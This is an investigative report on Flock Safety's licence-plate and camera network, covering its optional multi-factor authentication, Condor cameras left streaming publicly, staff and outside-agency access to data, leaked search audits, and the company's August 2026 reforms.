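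This kind of MFA protects against phishing by checking the web address. The browser sends the device the site's address, and the device uses a private key only for the address where the officer registered it. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key to use and the attacker gets nothing to pass on, even if the officer overlooks a wrong letter in the address. This MFA would also have made the sharing with federal agents more awkward, since a detective would have had to lend out a physical device or be present at the login.

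The lawmakers noted that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, calls phishing-resistant MFA "the gold standard", that federal agencies must use it, and that Flock did not "natively support" it. However, according to its sheet of answers, Flock lets departments use single sign-on, in which officers log in through their employer's own identity system and Flock accepts the result. A department could get phishing-resistant logins for Flock by requiring hardware keys in that system, but it would need the staff and the will to set this up.

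Many infostealers also copy the small files that keep a browser logged in. An attacker with a recent copy may be able to continue an officer's session without logging in, even if the officer uses a hardware key, until the session expires or Flock cancels it.

### The legal argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that Flock's failure to require MFA was probably unfair.

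The case against Flock is strong on the second condition, because drivers can't choose whether a police camera photographs them or control how a detective in another state logs in. Flock would also struggle to show that making MFA optional had significant benefits, since it mainly saves officers a few seconds. Injury is harder to establish because the lawmakers had evidence of stolen passwords but no example of a thief using one to follow somebody. The FTC would therefore have to argue that harm was likely. Flock could answer that it offered MFA and the police departments declined it.

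The lawmakers cited four precedents: Uber, the ride-hailing company; Chegg, which sells study help to students; Drizly, an alcohol delivery service; and Blackbaud, which makes software for charities. They wrote that in each case the FTC "held" that failing to require MFA is an unfair practice. Wyden's press release more accurately calls the cases settlements. The companies settled before any court had ruled on the FTC's argument, so the cases are better evidence of what the agency is prepared to pursue than of what a judge would decide. Blackbaud is the closest match because its software holds information about charity donors who may never have heard of the company, much as Flock holds information about drivers who may never have heard of Flock.

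If the FTC found a violation, Flock could face sanctions, compulsory security reforms or limits on how it deploys its technology, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety*. The lawmakers also pointed to state law. California requires anyone operating a plate reader system to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" against unauthorised access.

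### Flock's answer, and compulsory MFA in August 2026

Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, responded that the company now turned MFA on by default and that 97% of its law enforcement users had adopted it, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity protections*. If the remaining 3% were also the share of departments without MFA, around 150 of the 5,000 would have been logging in with only a password. The figure supports Flock's claim that most of its customers were better protected than the letter implied, but it is less reassuring about the network as a whole, because an attacker can pick the weakest account and search from there.

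Flock says it made MFA the default in November 2024 and then contacted thousands of police agencies to help them enable it. But Palos Heights still did not have MFA in January 2025, so the new default evidently did not switch it on for every existing customer. In its sheet of answers, Flock misleadingly presents "Flock does not require Multi-Factor Authentication for customers" as a false claim, then rebuts it by describing the default. Flock wrote the sheet after admitting to Congress that the claim was true, since the sheet mentions Jordan's video from November 2025.

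At the start of August 2026, nine months after the letter, Flock made MFA mandatory for anyone logging in, as Langley (2026) announced on August 13 in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Flock Safety (2026) confirmed in *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* that the rule also covers businesses and other private customers. A stolen password alone should therefore no longer be enough to get into an account.

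Neither announcement specifies which kinds of MFA count. It is unclear whether Flock still accepts text-message codes or has added its own support for hardware keys, so the lawmakers' complaint about phishing may still apply.

Langley also announced an automatic lockout, which will suspend an account whose activity meets Flock's criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator has reviewed it. Flock has not published the criteria. The lockout could catch an intruder who logs in and searches in bulk, but would be less likely to catch one who looks up a single plate every few days. By the end of 2026 the company will also require a case code for every police search except emergency searches, which an administrator must review. In The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*, Chad Marlow of the ACLU called several of the August measures "merely retreads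 of previous inadequate safety measures".

The FTC did not respond when The Record asked about the lawmakers' letter in November 2025, and it does not appear to have announced any action against Flock by early December 2026. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so one could be under way. On August 26, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee, opened his own investigation and asked Langley how Flock protects Americans' data, according to his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026).

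## Video cameras left open to the internet, December 2025 to March 2026

On December 22, 2025, Benn Jordan released a new video and 404 Media published an article reporting that dozens of Condors, Flock's pan-tilt-zoom cameras, were streaming live video on the open internet. Anyone with the address of a camera's web page could watch, without a stolen police password or physical access to the camera.

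In 404 Media's podcast interview *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, Jordan said he found the cameras late one night while using a search engine that catalogues internet-connected devices. Some of the results matched what he knew about Flock's plate readers. He found about 40 cameras, saw that at least ten were active and then stopped counting. Jon Gaines, who is better at this kind of search, found more.

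404 Media reported at least 60 exposed Condors. Engadget later reported at least 70 cameras, a figure that probably comes from Jordan's video. According to a summary of the video in Law Officer's *Flock Exposed* (2025), Jordan and Gaines found nearly 70 devices, "many" of them Condors, so the higher figure may include other equipment. Flock has acknowledged a problem only with Condors. Its *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), published the day after the video, said that the problem affected a "very small number" of them and no plate readers, audio devices or trailers.

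That description is fair relative to the size of the network, since Flock had 13,231 Condors in service that month and 60 would be about 0.45% of them. More may have been exposed, because a search engine lists only the devices it has reached, and 404 Media said it didn't know whether it had found them all. Flock did not answer when 404 Media asked how many cameras were involved.

### What the reporter and Jordan saw

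A 404 Media reporter checked the discovery by going to Bakersfield and standing in front of two of the cameras. At the first, above a traffic signal by a business park, he walked into the intersection and waved. He could see himself in the camera's feed on his phone, and colleagues hundreds of miles away could see him too. At the second, near a shopping mall, he walked his dog past the camera and filmed the camera as it recorded him.

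This test ruled out the possibility that the pages showed old recordings, a demonstration or another company's cameras. Jordan repeated it on a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, a city whose $348,000 Flock contract includes 64 Condors. He stood under a camera and read out Flock's statements about security while the camera streamed him. When people on the path asked what he was doing, he showed them the live video of themselves on his phone. Nobody tested most of the other cameras this way, but Flock confirmed the exposure.

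The cameras covered places such as a playground, a swimming pool, a church, a skatepark and several cul-de-sacs. Jordan saw children without an adult nearby, shoppers loading Christmas presents into their cars and a woman jogging alone on a forest trail. The scene that affected him most was a man of about 30 who looked around, got on a playground swing and enjoyed himself for fifteen minutes. Jordan thought the man would not have done it if he had known someone was watching.

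Some of the footage was detailed enough to identify people. According to Law Officer, Jordan matched one face to professional, medical and financial information within minutes. The Condors' automatic zoom made identification easier by giving strangers closer views of passers-by than a fixed wide-angle camera would have. The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in an international database of harm involving AI, counts the exposure as an "AI Incident" partly because of this zoom, although the security failure itself did not involve AI.

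### Why a month of recordings is worse than a live view

Anyone could also watch or download each exposed camera's recordings from the past 30 days, or 31 by Jordan's count. If all 60 cameras recorded around the clock, they held 1,800 days of footage, or nearly five years.

An archive lets a viewer choose a person and look back to see when they usually pass, whether they are alone and which way they go, while a live view is useful only to someone watching at the right moment. Jordan gave WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* the example of learning that a particular woman walks alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. One sighting would reveal little, but a stalker who saw her at the same time every Tuesday for a month would know when to be there.

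The archive also makes the length of the exposure less important. A camera open for one hour exposed the previous month of video, and one open for two weeks exposed about six weeks of it. Closing the page blocks new visitors but doesn't delete copies that earlier visitors made.

Flock described the video as comparable to what anyone could observe from a public road, and Castaldo wrote that viewers would see nothing more than someone standing directly under the camera. That is roughly true of a live picture from one camera, but a person standing there could not see last month's footage or watch 60 cameras in different states at once. They would also lack the cameras' zoom, which let 404 Media's reporters see that the man on rollerblades in Brookhaven was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. In a 2023 webinar for police, a Flock consultant said the cameras could identify people and their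 clothing from up to half a mile away.

### How the cameras became reachable

Flock's devices normally use a private cellular network, where a Condor camera can send video to the cloud but has no address that outsiders can reach.

Each Condor also runs a small web page that technicians use to set it up and diagnose faults. Flock meant this page for someone standing at the camera and did not protect it with a password. The missing password posed little risk from outsiders while the camera was on the private network.

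According to Castaldo, that changed when a carrier moved some of the cameras to the public network. Companies that scan the internet send connection requests to huge numbers of addresses and store the replies in a searchable catalogue. The Condors could now receive these requests and responded with their maintenance pages. Jordan found the pages in such a catalogue and opened them like any other website.

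The cameras were open to everyone only because two safeguards were missing at once, as the possible combinations show:

| Network | Password on the page | Who could open the page |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Yes | People with access to the private network and the password |
| Private | No | Anyone with access to the private network |
| Public | Yes | Anyone with the password, though strangers could find the login screen |
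| Public | No | Anyone |

Flock had never put a password on the cameras, so a single change by a carrier left them open to the internet. Van Pelt makes this point in his review of Castaldo's post. In that post, Castaldo compared good security to an onion with many layers and listed the checks that Flock carries out while developing a product. Van Pelt replied that, in all those checks, nobody had asked for a username and password.

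He also argues that Verizon's staff could have watched the cameras even without the mistake. This is plausible for the engineers who run the private network, but he goes too far in suggesting that everybody at Verizon had "unfettered access", because a large phone company is unlikely to let its retail staff into a business customer's private network.

404 Media's reporter described the streams as unencrypted, although Flock Safety promised encryption in its written answers to critics. But encryption would not have prevented this exposure, because a page that required no password would have decrypted the video for every visitor.

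#### How long the cameras were open

Nobody has published the exposure's start and end dates. Castaldo wrote of "a short amount of time" in 2025, while 404 Media's interviewer said the cameras had been streaming for at least days and perhaps weeks.

Jordan was probably not the only outsider to find the cameras. One camera's logs showed playback errors from 45 minutes before his first visit, which suggested to him that someone else had tried to watch a recording. He admitted he couldn't prove it, and the errors might have come from a Flock technician. He also received an email from someone who had independently found a similar camera through a search engine. The email is better evidence, although it arrived after he had told his collaborators, and he has not published it.

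Flock apparently had no alarm for this kind of change, because Castaldo wrote that the company built one afterwards. He also wrote that Flock continuously scans its infrastructure. The scans missed the cameras, possibly because they checked only Flock's own addresses, while the cameras' new public addresses would have belonged to the carrier. Flock could still have found the cameras in the same catalogue Jordan used.

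### Flock's two explanations

Flock did not explain the cause when 404 Media asked, or in its public statement the next day. But Chris Colwell, Flock's senior vice president for customer experience, told police departments in an email that the affected units were part of a standard process for testing whether cameras work reliably with carriers such as Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. WPTV obtained the email through a public records request.

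Castaldo's March 2026 account doesn't mention testing. He blamed an unnamed carrier for the move between networks and called it a rare configuration error. Van Pelt writes in *The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation* that Flock blamed Verizon, but he shows no document in which Flock did so.

Both explanations can be true. Testing a camera with different carriers involves connecting it to their networks, and a carrier could have put the test cameras on the wrong network. In that case, Colwell explained why these particular cameras were affected, and Castaldo explained what went wrong. The explanations would conflict only if Flock itself had chosen the public network for its tests.

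The explanations give different impressions of who was responsible, since Colwell described a process that Flock ran and Castaldo described a mistake by another company. The cameras were in use on real streets, though Colwell's mention of testing could suggest they were spare units in a laboratory. One belonged to the public safety camera system in downtown Cedar Rapids, Iowa, according to *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras* (Nieland, 2025). If Colwell was right, Flock was testing network connections on cameras that customers were using.

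A carrier record of the change, showing its date and who requested it, would settle the question, but neither company has published one. Flock is responsible for the missing password under either explanation, because leaving it out was its own design choice.

### What an outsider could do besides watch

Flock and its critics agree that strangers could see live and recorded video. They disagree about whether strangers could interfere with the cameras.

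| Action | Who reported it | Flock's position | Did anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch live video | 404 Media and Jordan | Agrees | Yes |
| Watch recordings | 404 Media and Jordan | Agrees | Yes |
| Read logs | 404 Media and Jordan | Describes the page as a diagnostic tool | Yes |
| Change settings | 404 Media | Denies "camera control" | No |
| Delete recordings | Jordan and WPTV | Denied it in March 2026 | No known test |
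| Point or zoom the camera | Neither 404 Media nor Jordan in his interview | Denied it | No known test |

Part of the dispute is about the word "control". 404 Media reported that the "administrator control panels" were open and that visitors could change some settings and run diagnostics. It did not report that anyone could steer a camera. Dallas Observer's *Surveillance Company Used by Local Police Agencies Exposed for Security Flaw* later described the cameras as open to "tampering", which a reader could easily take to mean steering. Flock's denial about camera control may therefore be correct without contradicting 404 Media's original report.

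404 Media has the stronger case on whether visitors could change camera settings. Its reporters saw the pages, and Castaldo himself wrote that technicians use them to "set up" cameras, which suggests that the pages allowed changes. The reporters deliberately left the settings alone, so it is unclear which ones a visitor could have changed or how much damage that would have done.

The evidence that visitors could delete footage is weaker. Jordan told 404 Media that he "had the ability to delete that stuff", referring to the month of recordings. He had used the page, so he may well have seen a delete option, but he did not say he had tried it, which would have destroyed police video and might have been a crime. WPTV reported as fact that people could delete video, but it had interviewed Jordan and cited no other evidence, so its report is probably not independent confirmation. 404 Media's article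 didn't list deletion among the things visitors could do.

Castaldo wrote that there "is no way to control the camera, or delete or modify recorded video". He was well placed to know, since he could ask the engineers who built the page, but he offered no screenshot or technical description. He also wrote in the present tense three months after Flock had updated the cameras, so he might have been describing the page as it was in March rather than in December. Flock's statement of December 23 listed several things the page did not allow, including camera control and access to the cloud. The list did not include deletion, which would have been an obvious thing to rule out if Flock already knew it was impossible.

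The page therefore probably offered a way to delete recordings, or something that looked like one, but nobody has shown that it worked. If it did, somebody could have removed video of a crime before detectives asked for it, and a defence lawyer could ask whether a gap in the footage was deliberate. The harm would be smaller if Flock's cloud kept a second copy, but the company has not said whether it did. Flock could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the page's functions as they were in December 2025.

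### The fixes, and the complaint about disclosure

Flock worked with the carrier to correct the network settings and changed the maintenance page to require a username and password. If a carrier makes the same mistake again, a stranger who finds a camera should see only a login screen, and Flock's new alarm should alert the company.

Castaldo left out details that determine how much the login helps. If every Condor has the same password, one leak would give access to all of them. This is a reasonable concern because Gaines had found hard-coded credentials in Flock's plate readers.

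Flock said it notified the affected customers directly. It contacted the Cedar Rapids police the week the video came out, and the city announced the exposure on or shortly before December 24. Van Pelt complains that Flock did not tell customers proactively, and the timing in Cedar Rapids is consistent with that. Cities without affected cameras apparently heard less. Flock would not tell the Dallas Observer whether any North Texas cameras were involved, and most of the Florida police departments WPTV contacted would not say either.

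Castaldo complained that Jordan "did not ethically submit any information to Flock" before releasing his video. He accused Jordan of concealing the discovery while travelling to a camera, filming himself and editing the video. Castaldo dated the video to January 2026, but it came out on December 22, 2025.

Flock did hear about the problem before the public. Law Officer reported on the day of the video that Jordan had contacted Flock and received a response. In 404 Media's article, a Flock spokesperson said the company had already fixed the problem, so the cameras were apparently closed by the time readers learned about them. Castaldo may mean that nobody sent a formal vulnerability report, and van Pelt, who defends Jordan, also recalls that Jordan submitted nothing. But a journalist's request for comment seems to have had the same effect here as a report to a security team.

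Van Pelt defends going public by saying that Flock had left Gaines's earlier findings unfixed for months and could otherwise have buried another problem. That is a good reason to publish, but not to delay telling Flock. The plate reader flaws required new software or hardware, but Flock could close these pages quickly, and strangers could watch a playground until it did. Jordan could have alerted the company on the first day and published later.

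If Flock had closed the pages at once, 404 Media's reporter could not have watched himself in Bakersfield, and the public would have had to choose between Jordan's recordings and the company's statement that his claims were inaccurate. A delay of a day or two for independent checks is easy to justify, but Castaldo's complaint is stronger if the delay lasted weeks. Neither Jordan nor 404 Media has given the exact dates.

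### Whether Flock has "never been hacked"

In January 2026 Flock answered its critics in a blog post called "Has Flock Been Hacked?". It wrote that its cloud infrastructure "has never been compromised" and that no attacker had ever accessed or taken customer data. This, it said, was "not a matter of semantics or technical spin". The post's address now leads to *Flock Security Testing 2026*, by Castaldo (2026), but van Pelt (2026) quoted the original at length in a reply with the same title, *Has Flock Been Hacked?*.

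The Condor exposure doesn't contradict the claim about the cloud, because the video came directly from the cameras and nobody has shown that the maintenance pages gave access to anything beyond them. 404 Media described the exposure as a major misconfiguration rather than a hack of Flock's system.

Flock's claim about customer data is harder to defend. Van Pelt argues that it depends on how Flock's contracts define the term. In the standard contract he quotes, "Customer Data" means the images, audio and video that Flock makes available to the customer through its website, along with their metadata, but not "the underlying raw Footage captured by the Flock Hardware". Video taken directly from a camera could therefore fall outside the definition, even if strangers watched it.

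Cedar Rapids has a different contract, which says that Customer Data "will include the Footage", according to wording that van Pelt says the city gave to the ACLU of Iowa and University of Iowa researchers. Van Pelt reports that the exposed camera in the city streamed a man being put into an ambulance, where strangers could watch. That video was customer data under the Cedar Rapids contract, but Flock could argue that it would be only raw footage under the standard one.

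Even the standard definition doesn't clearly help Flock. If police could view the same video on Flock's website, that copy was customer data, and the company would have to argue that an identical copy on the camera was not. That distinction makes no difference to the man in the ambulance, though it may help decide who owns a file or may delete it.

Van Pelt goes further, saying that Flock chooses whichever definition gives it a clean record. He has no evidence that whoever wrote the blog post had the contract in mind. Flock could also defend its sentence by pointing to the word "attacker", since Jordan only opened unprotected pages. But most people reading a public blog post would expect "customer data" to include video from their city's police cameras, and would want to know that strangers had been able to watch it. The statement was misleading to those readers, whichever definition Flock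 intended.

A break-in at one of Flock's suppliers also limits what the company can claim. Flock Safety's *Notice of Salesforce Drift Incident* (October 14, 2025) disclosed that attackers had got into the company's account with Salesloft Drift, a sales automation tool, and used it to gain limited access to its records in Salesforce, a customer database. The attack targeted more than 750 companies. The Flock information at risk included names, business phone numbers and email addresses, the text of support requests and some camera locations. Flock said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' information, and that the attackers had not reached its production platforms.

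This incident was minor compared with a theft of plate records. It contradicts the claim that nobody has hacked Flock, but not the narrower claim that nobody has hacked Flock's own cloud platform. According to van Pelt, Colwell made the broader claim in a mass email on December 8, 2025, less than two months after the notice. Van Pelt paraphrases the email, so Colwell may have worded it more carefully.

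In its June 2026 statement on security, Flock Safety again used the narrower wording, which covered only its cloud platform. It dismissed the plate reader claims as a story about one camera that had never been in service. It did not mention the Condor cameras, which were in service when strangers could watch through them.

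## Who could see the data: staff, contractors and other agencies, December 2025 to autumn 2026

Flock's claim that nobody has hacked its cloud doesn't cover people who could get in without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw. From December 2025, journalists and residents found three such groups: overseas contractors who had been labelling Flock's footage, Flock sales staff who had been opening cameras in a community centre, and hundreds of police agencies that had been searching the data of a town that hadn't approved them.

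Access control has two parts. Authentication checks who a user is, and authorisation decides what that user may see or do. A thief with a detective's password can get past authentication. A salesperson who logs in under their own name and opens a camera in a gymnastics room also passes authentication, so only authorisation could stop them. Security standards cover both parts, usually through least privilege, the principle that people get only the access their work requires. The FBI's policy for criminal justice data and the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards institute, both include it. In *Flock Safety*, an October 2025 presentation on the city of Houston's website, Flock listed the FBI policy among the standards it meets and said it was "aligned" with NIST's framework.

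An auditor applying these standards mainly checks whether the party controlling the data approved the access, not whether anyone told the people in the pictures. A city can therefore pass an audit even if it misleads its residents about who has access.

### Overseas workers and an open web panel

In early December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* revealed that Flock had left an internal web panel open to the internet. Several tipsters had pointed the reporters to it. The panel tracked the output of annotators, people who label images and sounds so that software can learn to recognise them. Flock had also exposed training guides that explained how to review footage of people and vehicles in the United States. The company had hired annotators, some of them in the Philippines, through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Their jobs included categorising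 vehicles, transcribing number plates and classifying audio, according to Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism.

The panel went offline after 404 Media contacted Flock, which declined to comment. Leaving it open was an easily corrected mistake, much like leaving the Condor cameras without a password, but Flock hired the annotators deliberately. The practice is common in the industry because overseas labour is cheap, but customers had little reason to expect it, since Flock stated in its public FAQ that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage".

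The material does not show that annotators could search Flock's records or follow a particular car. An annotator who sees one picture at a time, without its location, learns far less than a police officer with a Flock login. The potential harm depends on what Flock removed from the pictures before sending them to annotators, which the company has not explained.

### Sales demonstrations in Dunwoody

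Businesses and other organisations can connect their own security cameras to a police department's Flock system. In Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, the Marcus Jewish Community Center did so, and the cameras it shared included some in a gymnastics room and at a pool. Jason Hunyar, a resident, obtained the city's access log for January 2025 to March 2026 through a public records request and found Flock employees in it. He published his analysis as *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*

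A Flock business development manager viewed cameras in a gym and at the main pool on July 23, 2025, and a vice president viewed the gymnastics camera on September 30, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). Employees also opened cameras at a playground and a school, as 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reported.

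Flock confirmed that its staff had used the cameras to demonstrate its products to other police departments. It said that Dunwoody belonged to a "demo partner program", in which cities authorise selected employees to do this, and that nobody was spying on children. It also complained that people online were calling the employees predators. That complaint is fair, since the mayor also described the viewing as part of a sales call and no published record suggests another motive. The published log entries identify cameras and dates but not who was in view, so Engadget went further than the evidence when it wrote that Flock employees "used footage of preschoolers to sell more cameras".

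It is less clear whether anyone had authorised the viewing. According to Footnote4a's activist report *Welcome to Dunwoody's Virtual Human Zoo*, a police major asked the community centre for access in September 2024 and promised that it was "solely for real-time critical incident response". The report also says the city has no record of the permission Flock claimed. Mayor Lynn Deutsch said she was "concerned and perplexed", so she at least had not known how Flock was using the cameras. Even a signed agreement with the city would not settle the matter, because the centre had given police access for emergencies and they could hardly grant Flock a right to use the cameras for sales.

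The police made a separate mistake. In January 2026 Hunyar told officials that the department had given outside agencies access to the centre's cameras, although that network was marked "DO NOT SHARE" in the system, a label that evidently didn't block sharing.

Flock stopped using Dunwoody for demonstrations and said it would train employees to use only more public places, such as retail parking lots. Employees can forget their training, so it is a weaker safeguard than a technical block. In April, the city also negotiated a new contract that forbids Flock from training its software on Dunwoody's data, which should keep the city's footage away from annotators.

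### "Flock City PD"

Hunyar's records also included a police department that doesn't exist. Koebler (2026), in *Flock City PD*, reported that Flock had run searches on real cameras under that department's name and from two similar accounts. The cameras were in Dunwoody, in Bryan, Texas, and in a handful of other places he could not identify.

The searches used FreeForm, which lets a user type a description and uses image-recognition software to find matches. Flock's staff searched for crowds, people in masks, a person in hospital scrubs, a man holding a rifle, and vehicles with Trump or "coexist" bumper stickers. The log recorded whether Flock's moderation software had allowed each search, shown a warning or blocked it. The software blocked searches for "vehicle a pretty girl would drive" and for a person with a Star of David. A search for a Star of David on a vehicle triggered a warning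 but could then go ahead.

Flock told Koebler that it ran some of the searches to show officers what they shouldn't look for and how the software would stop them. That explains the blocked searches well enough, but not the choice of cameras. A block would look the same on staged footage, while a search that got through could return pictures of real people with no connection to any crime.

Koebler's description of the account as a "fake" police department is a little strong, because its full name included the words "Law Enforcement Demo". But a council member skimming a list of several hundred agencies could easily mistake "Flock City PD" for a real town's police department.

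Flock created the account and ran the searches, though the cities may have agreed to share their cameras with the account. The company said the account no longer searches real cameras. It also said police agencies can no longer "form a sharing relationship with it", which suggests that they previously could, much as they would with a neighbouring town.

### Search audits released with the plates left in

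Flock's search audit is partly meant to let outsiders check how police use the cameras. A single search can cover as many as 80,000 cameras, and it appears in the log of every agency involved. Each agency therefore holds information about other agencies' investigations, which it may have to release under its state's public records law.

Most departments black out the plate numbers before releasing search records, but at least four released files with the plates plainly visible, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. One file, covering June 2025 alone, contained more than 700,000 searches by hundreds of agencies. It gave the time of each search, the officer's name, the stated reason, the plate and, in some cases, a case number.

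A suspect could use such a file to learn that detectives were looking for their car. The files also exposed crime victims and people whom police had searched for on dubious grounds, such as protesters and a woman who had given herself an abortion. The files did not show where any of the cars had been. Cris van Pelt, the critic of Flock's security statements, combined the released files into a searchable website that he said covered more than 2.3 million plates. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had the same kind of data but withheld it to protect the people in it.

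Flock told police in December 2025 that it had "not been breached or compromised", and 404 Media agreed. A contractor working for Flock asked two of van Pelt's web hosts to take the site down, claiming among other things that it infringed Flock's intellectual property. Cloudflare, one of the hosts, found "insufficient evidence of a violation". Langley wrote to the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, that activists were turning public records requests into a weapon, and the chief replied that his residents' questions were "democracy in action".

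The immediate cause was an error by Flock's customers, but the product's design made the exposure much worse. Flock's exports included license plates by default, and one careless clerk could expose the work of hundreds of other departments.

Flock responded by removing license plates, vehicle descriptions and officers' names from the logs of outside searches. This prevents another leak of the same kind, but it also hides those details from the police department whose cameras were searched. Hiding plates only in copies meant for the public would have been a milder solution. The change also makes it harder for people to discover that an officer has used Flock to stalk them. According to Engadget, most of the known victims found out by looking up their own plates in released logs.

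### Sharing settings and unapproved agencies

Flock has consistently told customers that they control who sees their data. It wrote to NPR (2026) that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". In the clearest counterexample, hundreds of unapproved agencies searched the data of Pflugerville, Texas.

Petrovich (2026) reported in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that the 1.6 million outside searches took place between February 16 and August 15, 2026, and that there were about 315 of them for every search by the local police. They averaged roughly 8,800 a day, for a town with 28 cameras. Most of the officers were probably searching for a plate across a much larger area that happened to include Pflugerville.

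The city manager told council member Jonathan Coffman that staff had checked the settings and found statewide and national sharing correctly blocked. "It happened anyway," Coffman wrote, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. A city spokesperson said Flock had disclosed a bug that let Pflugerville's records appear in national searches, Tech Brew reported. By that account, a software fault caused the sharing, rather than a default setting or a choice by the police. Flock does not appear to have published its own technical explanation.

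Pflugerville had been checking Flock's monthly dashboard reports, which showed searches only by the local police and authorised agencies. Flock's public web page for the city listed 78 organisations, all in Texas. The search audit showed the true figure, 459, but apparently nobody at the city compared it with the dashboard before a resident, Sam Aly, requested a copy of the audit. The city manager had the cameras switched off and covered, and on August 25 the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

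Access by many outside agencies does not by itself indicate a fault. KUT News' *Austin-area cities are abandoning their Flock cameras* (2026) reports that police in nearby Round Rock chose to share data from 43 plate readers with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside Texas. The department did not have written agreements with all of them.

Customers can also open their data to other agencies by accident. Central Current's *Syracuse police exposed driver data to thousands of cops around the country* reports that police in Syracuse, New York, said they had opted into sharing "inadvertently". Under their contract, the data was supposed to stay inside the department. Reporters noticed that Syracuse had searched an Illinois department's records, which experts said was possible only if Syracuse had opened its own. An agency must open its own cameras to use regional lookups or the National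 Lookup Tool, according to The Texas Tribune, so an officer who only wants to search more widely can give other agencies access without meaning to.

Federal agencies searched one camera in Mountain View, California, between August and November 2024 through a nationwide setting that, the city says, Flock turned on without police permission or knowledge, according to ABC7 News' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*. A statewide lookup was also active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. More than 250 California agencies used it for about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body in a nearby city. The board wrote that the statewide setting had been on since the cameras were installed, which may mean Flock's software or installers enabled it by default.

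Flock Safety (2026) responded in a February email to California police, saying that customers "own and control" their data. It referred to "historical sharing settings" in certain communities and said it had upgraded the controls between March and June 2025. Those upgrades may have fixed the problem in California, but they came before the searches in Pflugerville.

#### Boston

Boston tried Flock's cameras in 2025. Its agreement with the company required data sharing to be off, but the city discovered that Flock was sharing data with outside law enforcement agencies, according to TechRadar's *Hackers found Flock cameras can track more than just cars*. A report on the pilot made the finding public in September 2026, and the city said it would not use Flock. Boston publishes annual reports on its departments' surveillance tools, including plate readers, according to the City of Boston's *Boston's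 Use of Surveillance Technology*.

The city's account points to Flock rather than the Boston police, but the technical cause is not established. It could have been a default setting that nobody switched off, an action by Flock's staff or a bug like Pflugerville's. Another possible explanation is the contract. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) had warned towns in January that some Flock contracts license the company to disclose police data, which might override a department's restrictive settings. Nobody has shown that Flock relied on such a clause in Boston.

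| City | Why unapproved agencies got in | Basis for that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pflugerville | Software fault | City officials, who say Flock disclosed a bug |
| Boston | Unknown, apparently on Flock's side | The city's report on its pilot |
| Mountain View | Company action or a default setting | The city's audit |
| Syracuse | Customer's choice, made by mistake | The police department's own admission |

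### Flock's changes in August 2026

Flock announced changes on August 13, 2026, less than two weeks before Pflugerville's vote. They make MFA compulsory and alter how long data is kept, who can search it and how departments check those searches. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reported that customers must adopt the formerly optional safeguards by January 1, 2027. The ACLU (2026) published objections to each of these changes the day Flock announced them.

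**Retention.** The standard retention period falls from 30 days to seven, but a new function called Evidence Mode will keep data for longer when a search is tied to a case number. The ACLU called the shorter period a possible "step in the right direction", though it recommends 48 hours. It worried that Evidence Mode might preserve everything a search covers, not only what police identify as evidence, so a nationwide search could keep a great deal of data indefinitely. Agencies can still choose longer periods where the law allows. Shorter retention would not have kept outsiders from accessing Pflugerville's data, but if the city used the standard 30 days, they would have found less than a quarter as much history under the new limit.

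**Offence filters.** Departments will be able to choose which types of offence outside agencies may search their data for. One city could let another search for stolen cars but not for people with immigration violations. The ACLU replied that Flock had tried this in June 2025 with a tool meant to block impermissible searches, and that officers got past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, but an officer can simply pick an acceptable reason from it.

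Filters might help a department like Round Rock's, which wants to share data widely but not for every purpose. They probably would not have helped Pflugerville, where the software was already failing to enforce one restriction and might have failed to enforce another.

Flock is making its Audit Assistance tool, which flags abnormal searches, mandatory for police, and the tool's warnings will trigger the automatic account lockout. Flock says more misuse was discovered after it introduced the tool. The ACLU pointed out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU asked for an independent evaluation.

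There is some evidence that the tool works. Savannah's police department fired six employees in August for searching for friends and family and letting an outside officer use the city's cameras, and said it learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function. But an audit usually catches misuse after the fact, as the EFF objected in 2025. A sheriff's lieutenant in South Carolina allegedly ran 62 unauthorised searches before losing his job, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm. The automatic lockout could shorten that delay, but it would have done little in Pflugerville, where the individual searches may have looked normal and the problem was which cameras they reached.

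Flock will require police to enter a case code from their department's own records system when they search. The ACLU asked how making an ineffective optional measure compulsory would improve it. Under the earlier version, one officer entered "I don’t remember the case number leave me alone", according to the headline of an article by Collins (2026).

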